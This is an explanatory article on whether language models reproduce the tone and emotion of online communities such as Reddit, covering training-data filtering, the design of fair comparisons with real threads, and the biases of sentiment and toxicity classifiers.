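# Do Language Models Reproduce the Emotion and Style of Online Communities?

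## What it means for a model to reproduce a community's tone

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting text, a word or part of a word at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing, some of it from online communities such as forums, news comment sections, and Reddit, where users post in topical groups called subreddits and vote each other's contributions up or down. Members of a community tend to share a way of writing as well as a subject, including slang, running jokes, a usual level of rudeness, and a sense of how much sympathy a complaint deserves. Researchers have begun to ask whether a model that writes as a member of such a community reproduces this way of writing, and especially its affect, meaning the emotion and attitude that a text expresses, such as anger, joy, warmth or contempt.

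*ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a real Reddit thread with a simulated one, both about trouble signing in to a streaming service. In the real thread, one user suggests calling support. Another describes being thrown off their parents' account and getting back in through a loophole. A third suggests casting from a phone, and someone replies that casting lowers the picture quality. Somebody else tells people to buy their own subscription and blames them for the rising price. Any one of the simulated comments could pass on Reddit, but the six together look odd because the users mostly agree with each other. Five of the six mention that the service worked yesterday, and nobody tells a story or objects to anything. The simulated comments are also similar in length, at 15 to 27 words, while the real ones range from 10 words to about 60.

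### How forum language enters a model

The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, consists of prediction. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, write the probability of a text as a product:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s stands for a token, which is a word or a piece of one, and each factor is the probability of that token given everything before it. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and is then adjusted to make the token the human writer chose more probable. This trains the model on how people write as well as what they say. On a forum where people answer beginners' questions with sarcasm, a model that gives sarcastic replies a high probability will predict the replies better than one that favors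 polite ones. Because each prediction depends on the text so far, the model produces sarcasm when the context resembles that forum, but not necessarily elsewhere. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, described the model as "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of the text a user gave it. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

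Outsiders cannot say how much forum text went into the leading commercial models, because their developers publish little about their data. Open datasets give a rough idea. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by type of page, with comment sections and discussion forums as one type. Some developers add Reddit posts to their web crawls. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open dataset of three trillion tokens that includes them, and *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes the same practice at the chip company NVIDIA. *GLaM* (2021) and *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), which breaks down the training data of the model PaLM, show that Google's older models relied far more heavily on conversation.

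| Training data | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample (Wettig and colleagues) | Comment sections and forums | 8.3% of tokens |
| Dolma (Soldaini and colleagues) | Reddit posts and comments | 2.9% of tokens |
| NVIDIA's English data (Parmar and colleagues) | Reddit, plus small dialogue collections | 4.8% of tokens |
| GLaM (*GLaM*) | Conversations | 28% of the training mixture |
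| PaLM (*Searching for Needles in a Haystack*) | Social media conversations | 50% of the training mixture |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The first three measure the amount of stored text, and the last two measure how heavily training drew on it. The Dolma and NVIDIA figures also exclude any forum pages in the web crawls.

The selection of forum text probably affects a model's tone as much as the amount. Developers select text with quality filters, programs that score pages and keep the best. Wettig and colleagues calculated that FineWeb-Edu, a filter that favours educational pages, would cut the share of comment sections and forums in their sample from 8.3 to 4.4 percent, while another filter, DCLM-fasttext, would raise it to 12.4 percent. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that half of the positive examples used to train DCLM-fasttext came from a collection of instructions and answers.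 The rest came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations, with each question joined to its top-voted answer. A filter trained on such examples may well let in more patient, explanatory forum text without letting in more quarrels.

The rules for Reddit are stricter. Soldaini and colleagues dropped comments under 500 characters, comments with fewer than three votes (upvotes minus downvotes), comments that moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits. They also stored each comment as a separate document, because small test models did better on benchmarks when trained on single comments than on whole threads. In the real streaming thread, as Yu and colleagues print it, no comment reaches 500 characters. A model trained on this part of Dolma therefore gets long, upvoted comments without the remarks they answer.

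Parmar and colleagues kept the longest chain of replies under each post and kept track of who was speaking. But they removed every conversation with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, where the score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how rude or hostile a text is. This rule is most likely to remove a forum's angriest exchanges.

Filtering makes forum language milder before it reaches a model, but some hostile text still gets through. For the Dolma training dataset, Soldaini and colleagues trained classifiers to find hateful and obscene sentences and tested two cut-offs on the web crawl. The strict cut-off removed 29 to 35 percent of the text and gave better benchmark results. They chose the lenient one, which removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent, because they needed the volume of text.

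Votes had become a quality filter for training data some years before Dolma, and well before anyone trained a model to win upvotes. To build GPT-2's training set, Radford and colleagues collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three karma, Reddit's tally of votes. They read karma as a sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or just funny. There were 45 million links, and the version of the dataset that they used held slightly over 8 million documents after cleaning. The rule selected linked pages, so it did not bring in Reddit's own comments. Soldaini and colleagues cite that dataset as a precedent for their three-vote rule, which does apply to comments, and they justify the rule by saying that low-scoring content is more likely to lead to emotionally charged discussion.

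Both Dolma and the NVIDIA dataset took their Reddit text from Pushshift, an independent archive. Since then, access has come to depend on contracts with Reddit. Reddit announced agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May, both giving access to current posts through its data interface. In its stock-market filing that February, Reddit put the total value of its data licences at 203 million dollars, over terms of two to three years. The contracts show that AI companies will pay for forum text, but not how much of it ends up in a given model or how it is filtered first.

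### What assistant training does to tone

A base model continues text. If a user gives it a question from a forum, it may produce an answer, an insult or another question, since all of these follow questions on forums. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of requests and good responses, and usually also on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. The result is called an instruction-tuned model, or chat model. Parmar and colleagues found that web crawls contain little conversation, and they see this as one reason models need further training before they chat well.

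This second stage changes the model's manner as well as its usefulness. The people who write and rate the examples generally favour courteous, orderly and safe responses, whatever the subject, so the training pushes the model towards one voice. When a user asks for an angry comment about a price rise, a chat model writes it in response to the request and with an assistant's habits, whereas a base model would continue a page of angry comments.

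For this reason, a test of one kind of model cannot replace a test of the other. The two also need different inputs. A chat model takes an instruction, often a persona prompt describing the user it should write as, while a base model works best when given part of a thread to continue. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on replies from X, Bluesky and the subreddit r/politics, including both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A trained classifier was generally less accurate at telling the base models' replies from people's, a difference that an average over all nine models would have hidden. Testing both versions of a model also helps explain why its replies are milder than the community's. The pretraining data or its filtering is a likely cause if both versions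 are milder, and the assistant training is a likely cause if only the chat version is.

### Match, attenuation and amplification

Generated and real text *match* on a measure, such as the rate of angry comments, if they differ no more than two samples of real text differ from each other. This baseline is needed because even two batches of threads from the same forum are never identical. Yu and colleagues score threads on twelve measures, including politeness, disagreement and variety of emotion, and apply two statistical tests to each. Their generator plans a discussion from a real example before writing it. Using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it produced threads about celebrities that did not differ significantly from real ones on any of the twelve measures. They caution that a non-significant result means only that the tests found too little evidence of a difference.

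*Attenuation* means that the model shows less of a trait than the community does, and *amplification* means that it shows more. Yu and colleagues also tested OASIS, a simulated social network whose users are all language models. Its comments open with direct disagreement less often than real Reddit comments do (attenuation) and with agreement more often (amplification). Amplification therefore need not involve hostility, since it can also make a forum too friendly. Because one system can attenuate disagreement while amplifying agreement, each term applies to a single measure rather than to tone as a whole.

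Whether a model seems to reproduce a community's tone also depends on the level of comparison. Researchers can compare the properties of individual comments, but even at this level averages can mislead. Suppose that ten of a community's hundred comments have a toxicity score of 0.9 and the other ninety score zero, for an average of 0.09. A model that writes a hundred faintly irritable comments, each scoring 0.09, has the same average but has produced no hostile comments.

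At the level of the thread, tone depends on how comments relate to each other. In the ThreadBench data, 46 percent of real comments reply to another comment. In OASIS, every comment replies to the original post, so commenters could not argue with each other, however well their comments were worded. The streaming example also fails at this level because it repeats "same here," which would be ordinary if written once.

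At the community level, tone covers many threads and includes whatever distinguishes one forum from another. A model can produce a believable thread every time and still fail to reproduce a subreddit's mix of mostly calm discussions and a few vicious ones. Success in one community also does not carry over to another. The combination of generator and model that passed all twelve measures on celebrity threads passed only seven each on health and news threads.

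### Two opposed expectations

People who reason from the training data expect a model to reproduce a community's habits, including the toxic ones. Training rewards accurate imitation of hostile and kind writers alike, and no filter catches everything. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from web text and found that language models could produce toxic text even from harmless ones. They also found toxic material in the web text used to train GPT-2, including pages shared in banned subreddits.

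People who start from the behaviour of chatbots expect nearly the opposite. They think that assistant training replaces the many voices of the web with one polite register, and that asking a model to write like a member of a rough forum changes the vocabulary more than the attitude. They would predict the row of sympathetic replies in the simulated streaming thread.

These expectations conflict less than they seem to if the first describes base models and the second describes chat models. Base models should then match their communities, but the filtering of Reddit data gives some reason to doubt this, because it could make a base model too mild before any assistant training begins. If a model has only a single polite register, the comments it writes for a support group for the ill and a forum for political argument should also resemble each other more closely than the real comments do. A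 model that wrote less hostile comments for both forums but kept the difference between them would count against the idea of a single register.

Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on countable features of the replies, such as word length, emoji and toxicity score, and ranked the features by how much they helped separate generated replies from human ones. Toxicity ranked near the top for nearly all nine models, including base models. The ranking shows that the two groups differ in toxicity, but not which is more toxic. This does not settle the dispute by itself, because a difference is consistent with both expectations.

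### Who needs the answer

Social scientists have the most immediate use for models that reproduce a community's tone. Many now experiment on simulated platforms instead of real ones, assuming that models can reproduce human communication. Pagan and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested this assumption rigorously. The direction of a model's errors matters to social scientists. For example, if a team wants to know whether a new ranking rule would reduce hostility, but its simulated users are hardly ever hostile, the simulation will tend to show little effect regardless of how the rule would affect real people.

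Software that flags rude comments helps moderators catch generated text only if that text is rude. If generated comments are less hostile than the members' own, they will pass the software more easily, and a forum could fill with agreeable filler that breaks no rule. If they are more hostile, moderators will have more abuse to remove.

People have worried about covert posting since the first fluent models. In 2019 OpenAI listed automating abusive or faked social media posts among the possible misuses of GPT-2, and at first released only a much smaller version. Someone who posts generated comments under a false identity wants at least each single comment to match the community's tone, since one comment is all that most readers see of a stranger. If chat models do fall back on one polite register, such a person will find it easier to blend into a courteous hobby forum than a rough one.

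## Setting up a fair comparison with real threads

To test whether a model matches, weakens or amplifies a community's tone, researchers compare samples of generated and real text. How they collect the samples can by itself create a match or a gap. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed social simulations built on language models and concluded that researchers still do too little to validate them.

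### Replies, threads or months

The smallest unit of comparison is a single reply. Pagan and colleagues asked each model to answer a real post as a particular user, then compared the answer with the user's actual reply. Both texts respond to the same post, so a difference between them cannot come from the subject. Pairing also lets researchers measure semantic fidelity, or how closely the generated reply matches the real one in meaning. But a post can draw many reasonable replies, and a model that disagrees where the user agreed may still have the community's tone. Researchers also cannot tell from single replies whether commenters repeat or contradict each other.

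Researchers can compare whole threads. *CARD* (2026), a simulator of Reddit discussions about credit cards, pairs each generated thread with a matching real one before comparing the two collections, so that both cover the same subjects. Yu and colleagues instead compare 150 generated threads in each domain with 150 real threads drawn separately, which tests whether the generated threads resemble the forum in general. Using whole threads yields fewer observations, because comments in a thread influence each other and a thread of forty comments therefore counts as one observation.

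A month of activity shows whether the same people come back and whether a few users write most of the posts, which a single thread can't show. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated the technology forum of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. The real forum averaged 576 users, 618 posts and 665 comments in 30 days. Simulating a whole forum also requires choosing how many users join each day, how often they post and what appears in their feeds. If the simulated forum turns out too hostile, any of these settings could be the cause.

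A thread is usually the best compromise for studying tone because it is long enough to contain a quarrel and short enough for a researcher to generate hundreds. Single replies suit questions about wording, and months of activity suit questions about forum-wide rules.

### What goes into the prompt

A prompt containing only the opening post tests what the model learned about a community in training. It also puts the model at a disadvantage, because real commenters have usually read some of the other comments and know the forum. If the model's comments are too mild, the missing context may be the reason.

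Pagan and colleagues therefore added information in steps. They began with the post alone, then added a description of the user, ten of the user's past replies, and finally related material from the user's earlier posts. Comparing the steps shows which information makes a difference, which a single prompt containing all of it cannot do. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, used only the user's history. They presented three earlier exchanges as if the model had written the replies, then asked it to answer a fourth post. Using a user's history is fair as long as it excludes the reply being tested.

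Showing the model a real thread is more problematic. ThreadPDG, a generator built by Yu and colleagues, starts from a real thread and keeps its number of comments, its reply pattern and the rough length of each comment. A planning step reads every real comment and specifies a stance and tone for its replacement. A separate step then writes the replacements without access to the real comments.

Part of the resulting match is copied directly from the real threads. With the older model GPT-4o mini, ThreadPDG passed only two to five of the twelve measures in each domain, yet it passed the one for average reply depth in all eight domains. On camera threads, it passed only the two measures of the reply tree's shape, which it had copied. Any model that fills the template's slots reproduces the tree, even if it fails to follow instructions about tone. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the dependence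 on real threads and suggest removing it in future work. Until then, a fair comparison would leave out the measures that the template fixes, or give every competing system the same template.

The real reply can also leak into the comparison after the model has finished writing, if researchers use it to choose among drafts. Pagan and colleagues had a model write 20 drafts of each reply and kept the one closest in meaning to the real reply. On Reddit, the kept drafts had a median similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a persona prompt without selection. The 20 drafts included good ones, but this method can't pick them out for a post that has no real reply yet.

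### Separate pools of real threads

Researchers use real threads to write prompts, set targets and judge the result. If the same threads serve more than one purpose, the generator may score well because its makers fitted it to the test. Yu and colleagues divide the threads in each domain into three pools that do not overlap. The seed pool supplies the threads that start each generation. The reference pool supplies example comments and the target values that ThreadPDG uses to choose among its drafts. The test pool supplies real threads only for the final comparison.

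Researchers also have to decide how to split the data. Yu and colleagues split by thread, so the same person may appear in two pools. Münker and colleagues split by user, so that a fine-tuned model could not benefit from having learned a test user's style. Pagan and colleagues could not do this because their prompts needed each user's history, so they divided each user's replies instead. For a whole forum, it is natural to split by time. Tomašević and colleagues set their simulation's parameters from ten 30-day periods and compared its output with data from other periods.

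### The real-versus-real baseline

Suppose that 12 percent of a forum's comments are angry and 9 percent of a model's are. This three-point gap means little if two samples of real comments often differ by four points, but if they rarely differ by more than one, the model understates the forum's anger. To find out, a researcher can repeatedly draw two samples of real comments, each the same size as those in the main comparison, and measure the difference between them. Yu and colleagues do this 200 times for each domain.

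Scores without this baseline can look better than they are. Münker and colleagues averaged each measured feature over all the replies in a collection and calculated the cosine similarity between the human and generated vectors of averages, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. For topic, emotion and sentiment in English, the prompted model scored 0.97, but they give no score for two sets of human replies. If two such sets scored 0.999, 0.97 would be a large gap. Vectors of averages tend to look alike because the same few features are large in both, and despite the high score, Münker and colleagues found clearly more positive emotion in the prompted replies.

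The baseline should have the same design as the main comparison. For paired replies, it should be a second person's reply to the same post. For simulated months, it should be the difference between real months, which can be large. In the ten periods that Tomašević and colleagues used for calibration, the number of comments ranged from 435 to 864. A simulated month with 800 comments would be within that range, though about 20 percent above the average.

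Researchers also need a baseline for variation, because averages can mislead. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most checked averages and fewer checked variation. The studies that checked variation usually found less diversity among the models than among people.

### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt gives different text each time. These differences largely average out over a thousand replies, each to a different post, because the replies are close to independent observations. But a thousand comments in one simulated forum are closer to a single observation, because an early insult can set the tone for everything after it. Tomašević and colleagues compare drawing conclusions from one run to relying on a single case study, and they ran their simulated month 30 times.

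Repeated runs of the same simulation can differ greatly. *MANGO Arena* (2026) measures how strongly a simulated supply chain run by language models amplifies swings in demand. When the experimenters ran one model twice with identical prompts, seeds and settings, some results differed by a factor of 16 or 17. A fire in the supply chain seemed to multiply the factory's swings by about six in one run but made almost no difference in the other. Forums may be less volatile, but they have the same kind of feedback.

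Repeating runs with the same prompt does not show whether its wording affects the results. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published game in which models converge on one of two letters. The original instructions told the model to answer as an outside observer. When they changed the instructions so that it answered as a player, the share of runs that settled on one particular letter rose from 0.35 to 1.00, over 20 runs of each version. They also cite an experiment in which presenting the same persona as prose, a list or a table changed one model's rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points, but another's by only about one point. A careful study therefore repeats its runs with more than one wording and publishes the prompts. In their review of 28 published simulations, Downes and colleagues could not determine the number of runs in 37 percent of cases.

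### Errors that spoil a comparison

**Threads from the training data.** A model trained on a thread may have partly memorized it. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched the public training data of the open model OLMo-2 for its test sentences, and found that the model's continuations were closer to the real text when the material was in that data. Researchers can check closed models only indirectly. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) found that fewer than 0.15 percent of outputs nearly copied the true text. That check detects copied words, but a model could also have learned that a thread turned nasty without memorizing any of its sentences.

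Another check uses threads posted after the training data ends. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand discussions, compared old Stack Exchange pages with Hacker News threads from early 2026 and found that models did not do consistently better on the old pages. But the two sets differ in more than age, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

New threads solve the memory problem, but they are more likely to include machine-written comments. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found almost no machine-written text on Reddit between January and November 2022, and a rising share after that. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an early estimate of around 2.5 percent of posts from 2022 to mid-2024. For the web as a whole, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained such text by August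 2026.

Machine text in the real sample makes a model look more human than it is. Let H be the human average on some measure, M the model's average, and c the machine-written share of the supposedly real sample. If those comments resemble the model's own, the sample's average is (1 − c)H + cM, and the measured gap is

M − [(1 − c)H + cM] = (1 − c)(M − H)

If c is 10 percent, the measured gap is a tenth smaller than the true one. Screening the sample with a detector works badly on short comments. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a detector threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of human texts flagged 29 percent of those only ten tokens long. Filtering by date is safer. Old threads may be in the training data and new ones may contain machine text, so it is best to test on both. If the results agree, neither problem is likely to explain them.

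Chat models tend to write too much. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), their short answers to a class exercise were two to three times as long as the students'. A longer comment has more room for an insult or a thank-you, so a difference in length can be mistaken for a difference in tone. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trims each human and machine pair to the same number of tokens. Trimming forum comments would cut off punchlines and parting shots, so it is better to request realistic lengths and then compare comments of similar length. Requesting the same length for every comment also creates a difference between models and people. Pagan and colleagues asked for one-sentence replies, and word count was among the features that best separated the models' replies from people's on Reddit.

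When a moderator removes a Reddit comment, the archive keeps only a marker in place of the text. *A Longitudinal Study of Italian and French Reddit Conversations* (2024) counted 26,000 removed comments in r/italy and 40,000 in r/france, which it had to exclude from its analysis of toxicity. The surviving text is probably milder than what members wrote, so a model that matched their original hostility would seem to exaggerate it.

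In *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024), researchers recovered removed text from 100 subreddits and judged that including it would barely change their results. But they were measuring what users say about moderators, which removed comments rarely mention. Moderators often remove comments for rudeness, so omitting them may matter more in a study of tone. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes a way to collect removed comments. The researchers saved comments as people posted them, checked again 24 hours later, and collected 4.6 million that moderators had removed. Whether to include such comments depends on whether the study is about what members write or what most visitors read.

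Deleted accounts cause a different gap. According to *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), around 25 percent of archived comments come from them. The text often survives, but without a username researchers can't link it to the rest of the user's history.

One subreddit can't represent all online talk. The Reddit results of Pagan and colleagues come entirely from r/politics, and those of *CARD* come entirely from talk about credit cards, so neither can show how a model handles a support group. Adding a forum with a very different level of hostility would help more than adding more political forums.

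### A checklist for an invented study

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chat model reproduces the hostility of a subreddit where cyclists and drivers argue about city streets. Its plan could look like this:

| Decision | The team's choice |
|---|---|
| Unit | Use whole threads with at least five comments, because the hostility develops between commenters. |
| Prompt | Show the opening post and the comments generated so far. Add ten example comments in a second condition. Never show a complete real thread. |
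| Pools | Split 900 threads into 300 for prompts, 300 for setting targets and 300 for testing. |
| Baseline | Split the test pool at random into two halves of 150 threads, measure the difference, and repeat 200 times. |
| Runs | Generate 150 threads five times with each of two prompt wordings. |
| Dates | Take the 900 threads from before November 2022, then repeat the test on threads newer than the model's training data. |
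| Length | Take target lengths from the second pool, and compare comments of similar length. |
| Removed comments | Count the removal markers. Save new comments live for a month to estimate how much hostility the archive lacks. |
| Scope | Limit the conclusion to this subreddit until a test on a calmer one, such as a bicycle repair forum, gives the same result. |

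## Measuring emotion, tone and style

Once a team has comparable samples of real and generated comments, it needs to score them. Human raters are slow, so most studies use software that scores thousands of comments in minutes. The software's mistakes may blur a difference between the samples, but they seldom reverse it if they affect both samples equally. Mistakes that fall mainly on one sample are more harmful because they can create the appearance of a difference where none exists.

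A classifier can make a model seem more hostile than the community it imitates, even when the two are equally hostile. Suppose 20 percent of the comments in each sample are hostile, and the classifier catches 90 percent of the model's hostile comments, which are blunt, but only 60 percent of the members', which are often sarcastic. The measured rates are then 18 percent for the model and 12 percent for the community. The real-versus-real baseline doesn't reveal this error, because both of its samples contain the same sarcasm. To find it, the team has to label a few hundred comments each from the model and the community by hand and calculate the classifier's error rate for each group.

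### Word lists

The simplest instruments look words up in a list. In VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014, each listed word has a positive or negative value. The program adds up the values in a text, adjusts them for negation, capital letters and words such as "very," and converts the sum x into a compound score between −1 and 1:

compound = x / √(x² + 15)

If "great" is worth 3 points and no other word in "Great, another price rise" is on the list, the comment scores 3/√24, or 0.61. Many researchers count scores of 0.05 or more as positive and −0.05 or less as negative, as *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) does. By that rule, this sarcastic complaint counts as clearly positive.

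VADER did well in its original tests, which *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) summarizes. Its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with people's average ratings of tweets, and it had an F1 score of 0.96 for sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. (F1 combines the share of a tool's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) However, when the researchers inspected the health posts they were studying, they found misleading scores on sarcasm, negation, mixed feelings and quotations. Forum users often quote a remark to attack it, and VADER scores the quoted words as if the user meant them.

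Subject matter also affects VADER's scores. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested it on short passages that convey emotions without naming them. The scores depended on words such as "died" in a story about a medical failure, and "error" and "block" shifted the scores of emotionally neutral technical passages. A computer-repair forum could therefore seem more negative than it is. This error largely cancels out if the real and generated threads cover the same subjects.

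A single scale from negative to positive also hides combinations of feelings. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) points out that Reddit users may be furious with short sellers, who bet that a share's price will fall, and still be eager to buy the share. The study used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to score each post for several qualities, including sarcasm, but had no hand-labelled posts to check those scores against.

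Other word lists sort words by theme. Empath, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2016, counts words in about 200 categories and can build new categories from a few example words. It helps show which themes a model overuses, but it would count "kill" towards violence even on a gaming forum, where the word often refers to play.

### Emotion classifiers

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. It gives each possible label a probability, and researchers usually keep the most probable one. It takes the whole text as input, so the same word can affect the result differently in different sentences.

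Many emotion classifiers are trained on *GoEmotions* (2020), a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions or "neutral." At least three people rated each comment, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), and the dataset includes only comments on which at least two agreed about a label. Raters chose "neutral" when they could not clearly assign an emotion, so the label covers puzzling comments as well as unemotional ones. A classifier trained on these labels may therefore make a forum full of in-jokes look less emotional than it is.

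Telling 27 emotions apart is hard. The first classifier trained on the dataset had an average F1 of 0.46 across all the labels, 0.64 when they were merged into six broad emotions, and 0.69 when they were merged into positive, negative and ambiguous groups. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reports 0.55 for the full set, the best result its authors knew of. It also cites evidence that more labels seem to fit a comment when the surrounding conversation is missing. For example, "Nice work" could express admiration or contempt, depending on what came before. A study of tone can usually rely more on broad groups than on fine distinctions such as annoyance versus disapproval.

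Errors can also depend on the author's gender. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) compared the output of word lists, classifiers and language models with the mood tags on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag each post with their own mood. All three kinds of tool made more errors on men's posts than on women's. Human raters showed the same pattern in a separate dataset, misjudging the emotion in 27.8 percent of cases when the author was a man and 23.6 percent when the author was a woman.

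Smirnov and colleagues also calculated how large a false difference this could produce. If two groups express an emotion equally often, and a tool misses it at rate e in women's posts and e + Δ in men's, the women's measured rate exceeds the men's by

(1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

With e at 20 percent and Δ at 10 points, the false difference is 14 percent. Among the combinations of tool and mood in the study, the false difference exceeded 10 percent in almost half and reached about 50 percent in some. The study did not test generated text, but the formula applies to any two groups. If a tool misses more emotion in the comments of a mostly male subreddit than in a model's comments, the model will look more emotional than the community even when it is not.

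Language models can also miss sarcasm. *Commander-GPT* (2025) lists tweets that methods based on language models misread. One method took literally a tweet saying that a visitor centre was "hopping today." Another method tended to treat hashtags as a sign of sarcasm. Such a method would find more sarcasm in whichever sample used more hashtags.

### Politeness and toxicity

Intel's *Polite Guard* is a classifier that labels text as polite, somewhat polite, neutral or impolite. It was trained on artificial customer-service exchanges and is 92 percent accurate on its own test set, but Intel does not guarantee its accuracy outside customer reviews, product reviews and corporate communications. A comment such as "Just get your own subscription!" is very different from those kinds of text. Chat models often write in a customer-service manner, so Polite Guard may well be more accurate on their comments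 than on comments written by people.

The standard tool for scoring the toxicity of comments has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers disagree about what the score means. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (Xu, Fan et al., 2025) interprets a score of 0.7 as meaning that seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) argues that the score has no such meaning, because Jigsaw scaled it against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real forum. Comparing the scores of two samples is therefore safer than interpreting a single score.

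Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and collected its known faults:

- It scores each text without its context, so "you absolute idiot" gets the same score between friends as between enemies.
- It used only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long comment had no effect.
- Its F1 was never above 0.33 when compared with people's judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, whatever cut-off researchers chose.
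- Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change. Rescoring the *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent and changed the ranking of 37 language models.

Because of the retraining, a team should score its real and generated comments in the same week and not compare its figures with those in an older paper.

Some developers, including Google, have used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers then use it to score the models trained on what is left. If the filter removed the hostility that Perspective detects, Perspective will miss much of the hostility that remains, so its scores could make a model look milder than it is.

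Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Perspective API* page. Researchers can keep using a fixed version of Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, but its makers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone. It would overstate the hostility of a forum where people swear cheerfully, and a chat model that imitates the forum without swearing would seem less hostile than its members. Researchers can also ask a language model to judge toxicity, but they then have to write the definition themselves, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend that they publish the prompt.

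### Reclaimed slurs, slang and dialect

Some communities have reclaimed slurs that outsiders use against them, and now use them among themselves with affection or pride. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), annotators rated posts containing such words as harmful 15.5 percent of the time when the author belonged to the group and 82.4 percent when the author did not. The models in the study flagged most of the reclaimed uses as harmful.

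Community members also disagree with each other about how to label posts. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators label 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement within the groups ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the labels annotators chose when told to imagine that the author was an outsider. A generated comment has no author inside or outside the community, so researchers should tell annotators to make the same assumption about the author of every comment, real or generated.

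*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on the same posts. None agreed reliably with the annotators. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are old by late 2026, so newer models may do better.

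Slang without slurs causes similar errors. *SLAyiNG* (2025) applied two classifiers to queer slang, one of them the hate-speech filter from the Dolma training dataset. Some ordinary slang terms scored as high as reclaimed slurs, perhaps because the classifiers scored them by their insulting mainstream meanings. The Dolma filter gave its highest toxicity scores to gay men's slang, while the other classifier gave its highest to bisexual women's. A study that used only one classifier could therefore rank the communities wrongly.

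*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) found bias against African American English in most of the tools it tested, which included VADER, Perspective and Detoxify. Perspective scored a text containing "The police murder us" as more toxic than one saying that African Americans deserve to die respectfully.

These errors mostly go in one direction, with classifiers overstating the hostility of communities that use slurs, slang or dialect among friends. If a chat model avoids that language, its comments score as less hostile, so classifier error accounts for part of the apparent attenuation.

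### Repetition, stories and reply trees

Some features of tone appear only when comments are compared with each other. One measure of repetition, self-BLEU-4, compares every pair of comments in a thread and averages the overlap in sequences of up to four words. It misses paraphrases, so researchers also calculate the cosine similarity between two comments' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

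Yu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a thread about whether a monitor is better than a TV for gaming. The average similarity between two comments is 0.34 in the real thread and 0.84 in the version from OASIS, the simulated social network. All 14 of the OASIS comments mention a desk, and three open with the same sentence.

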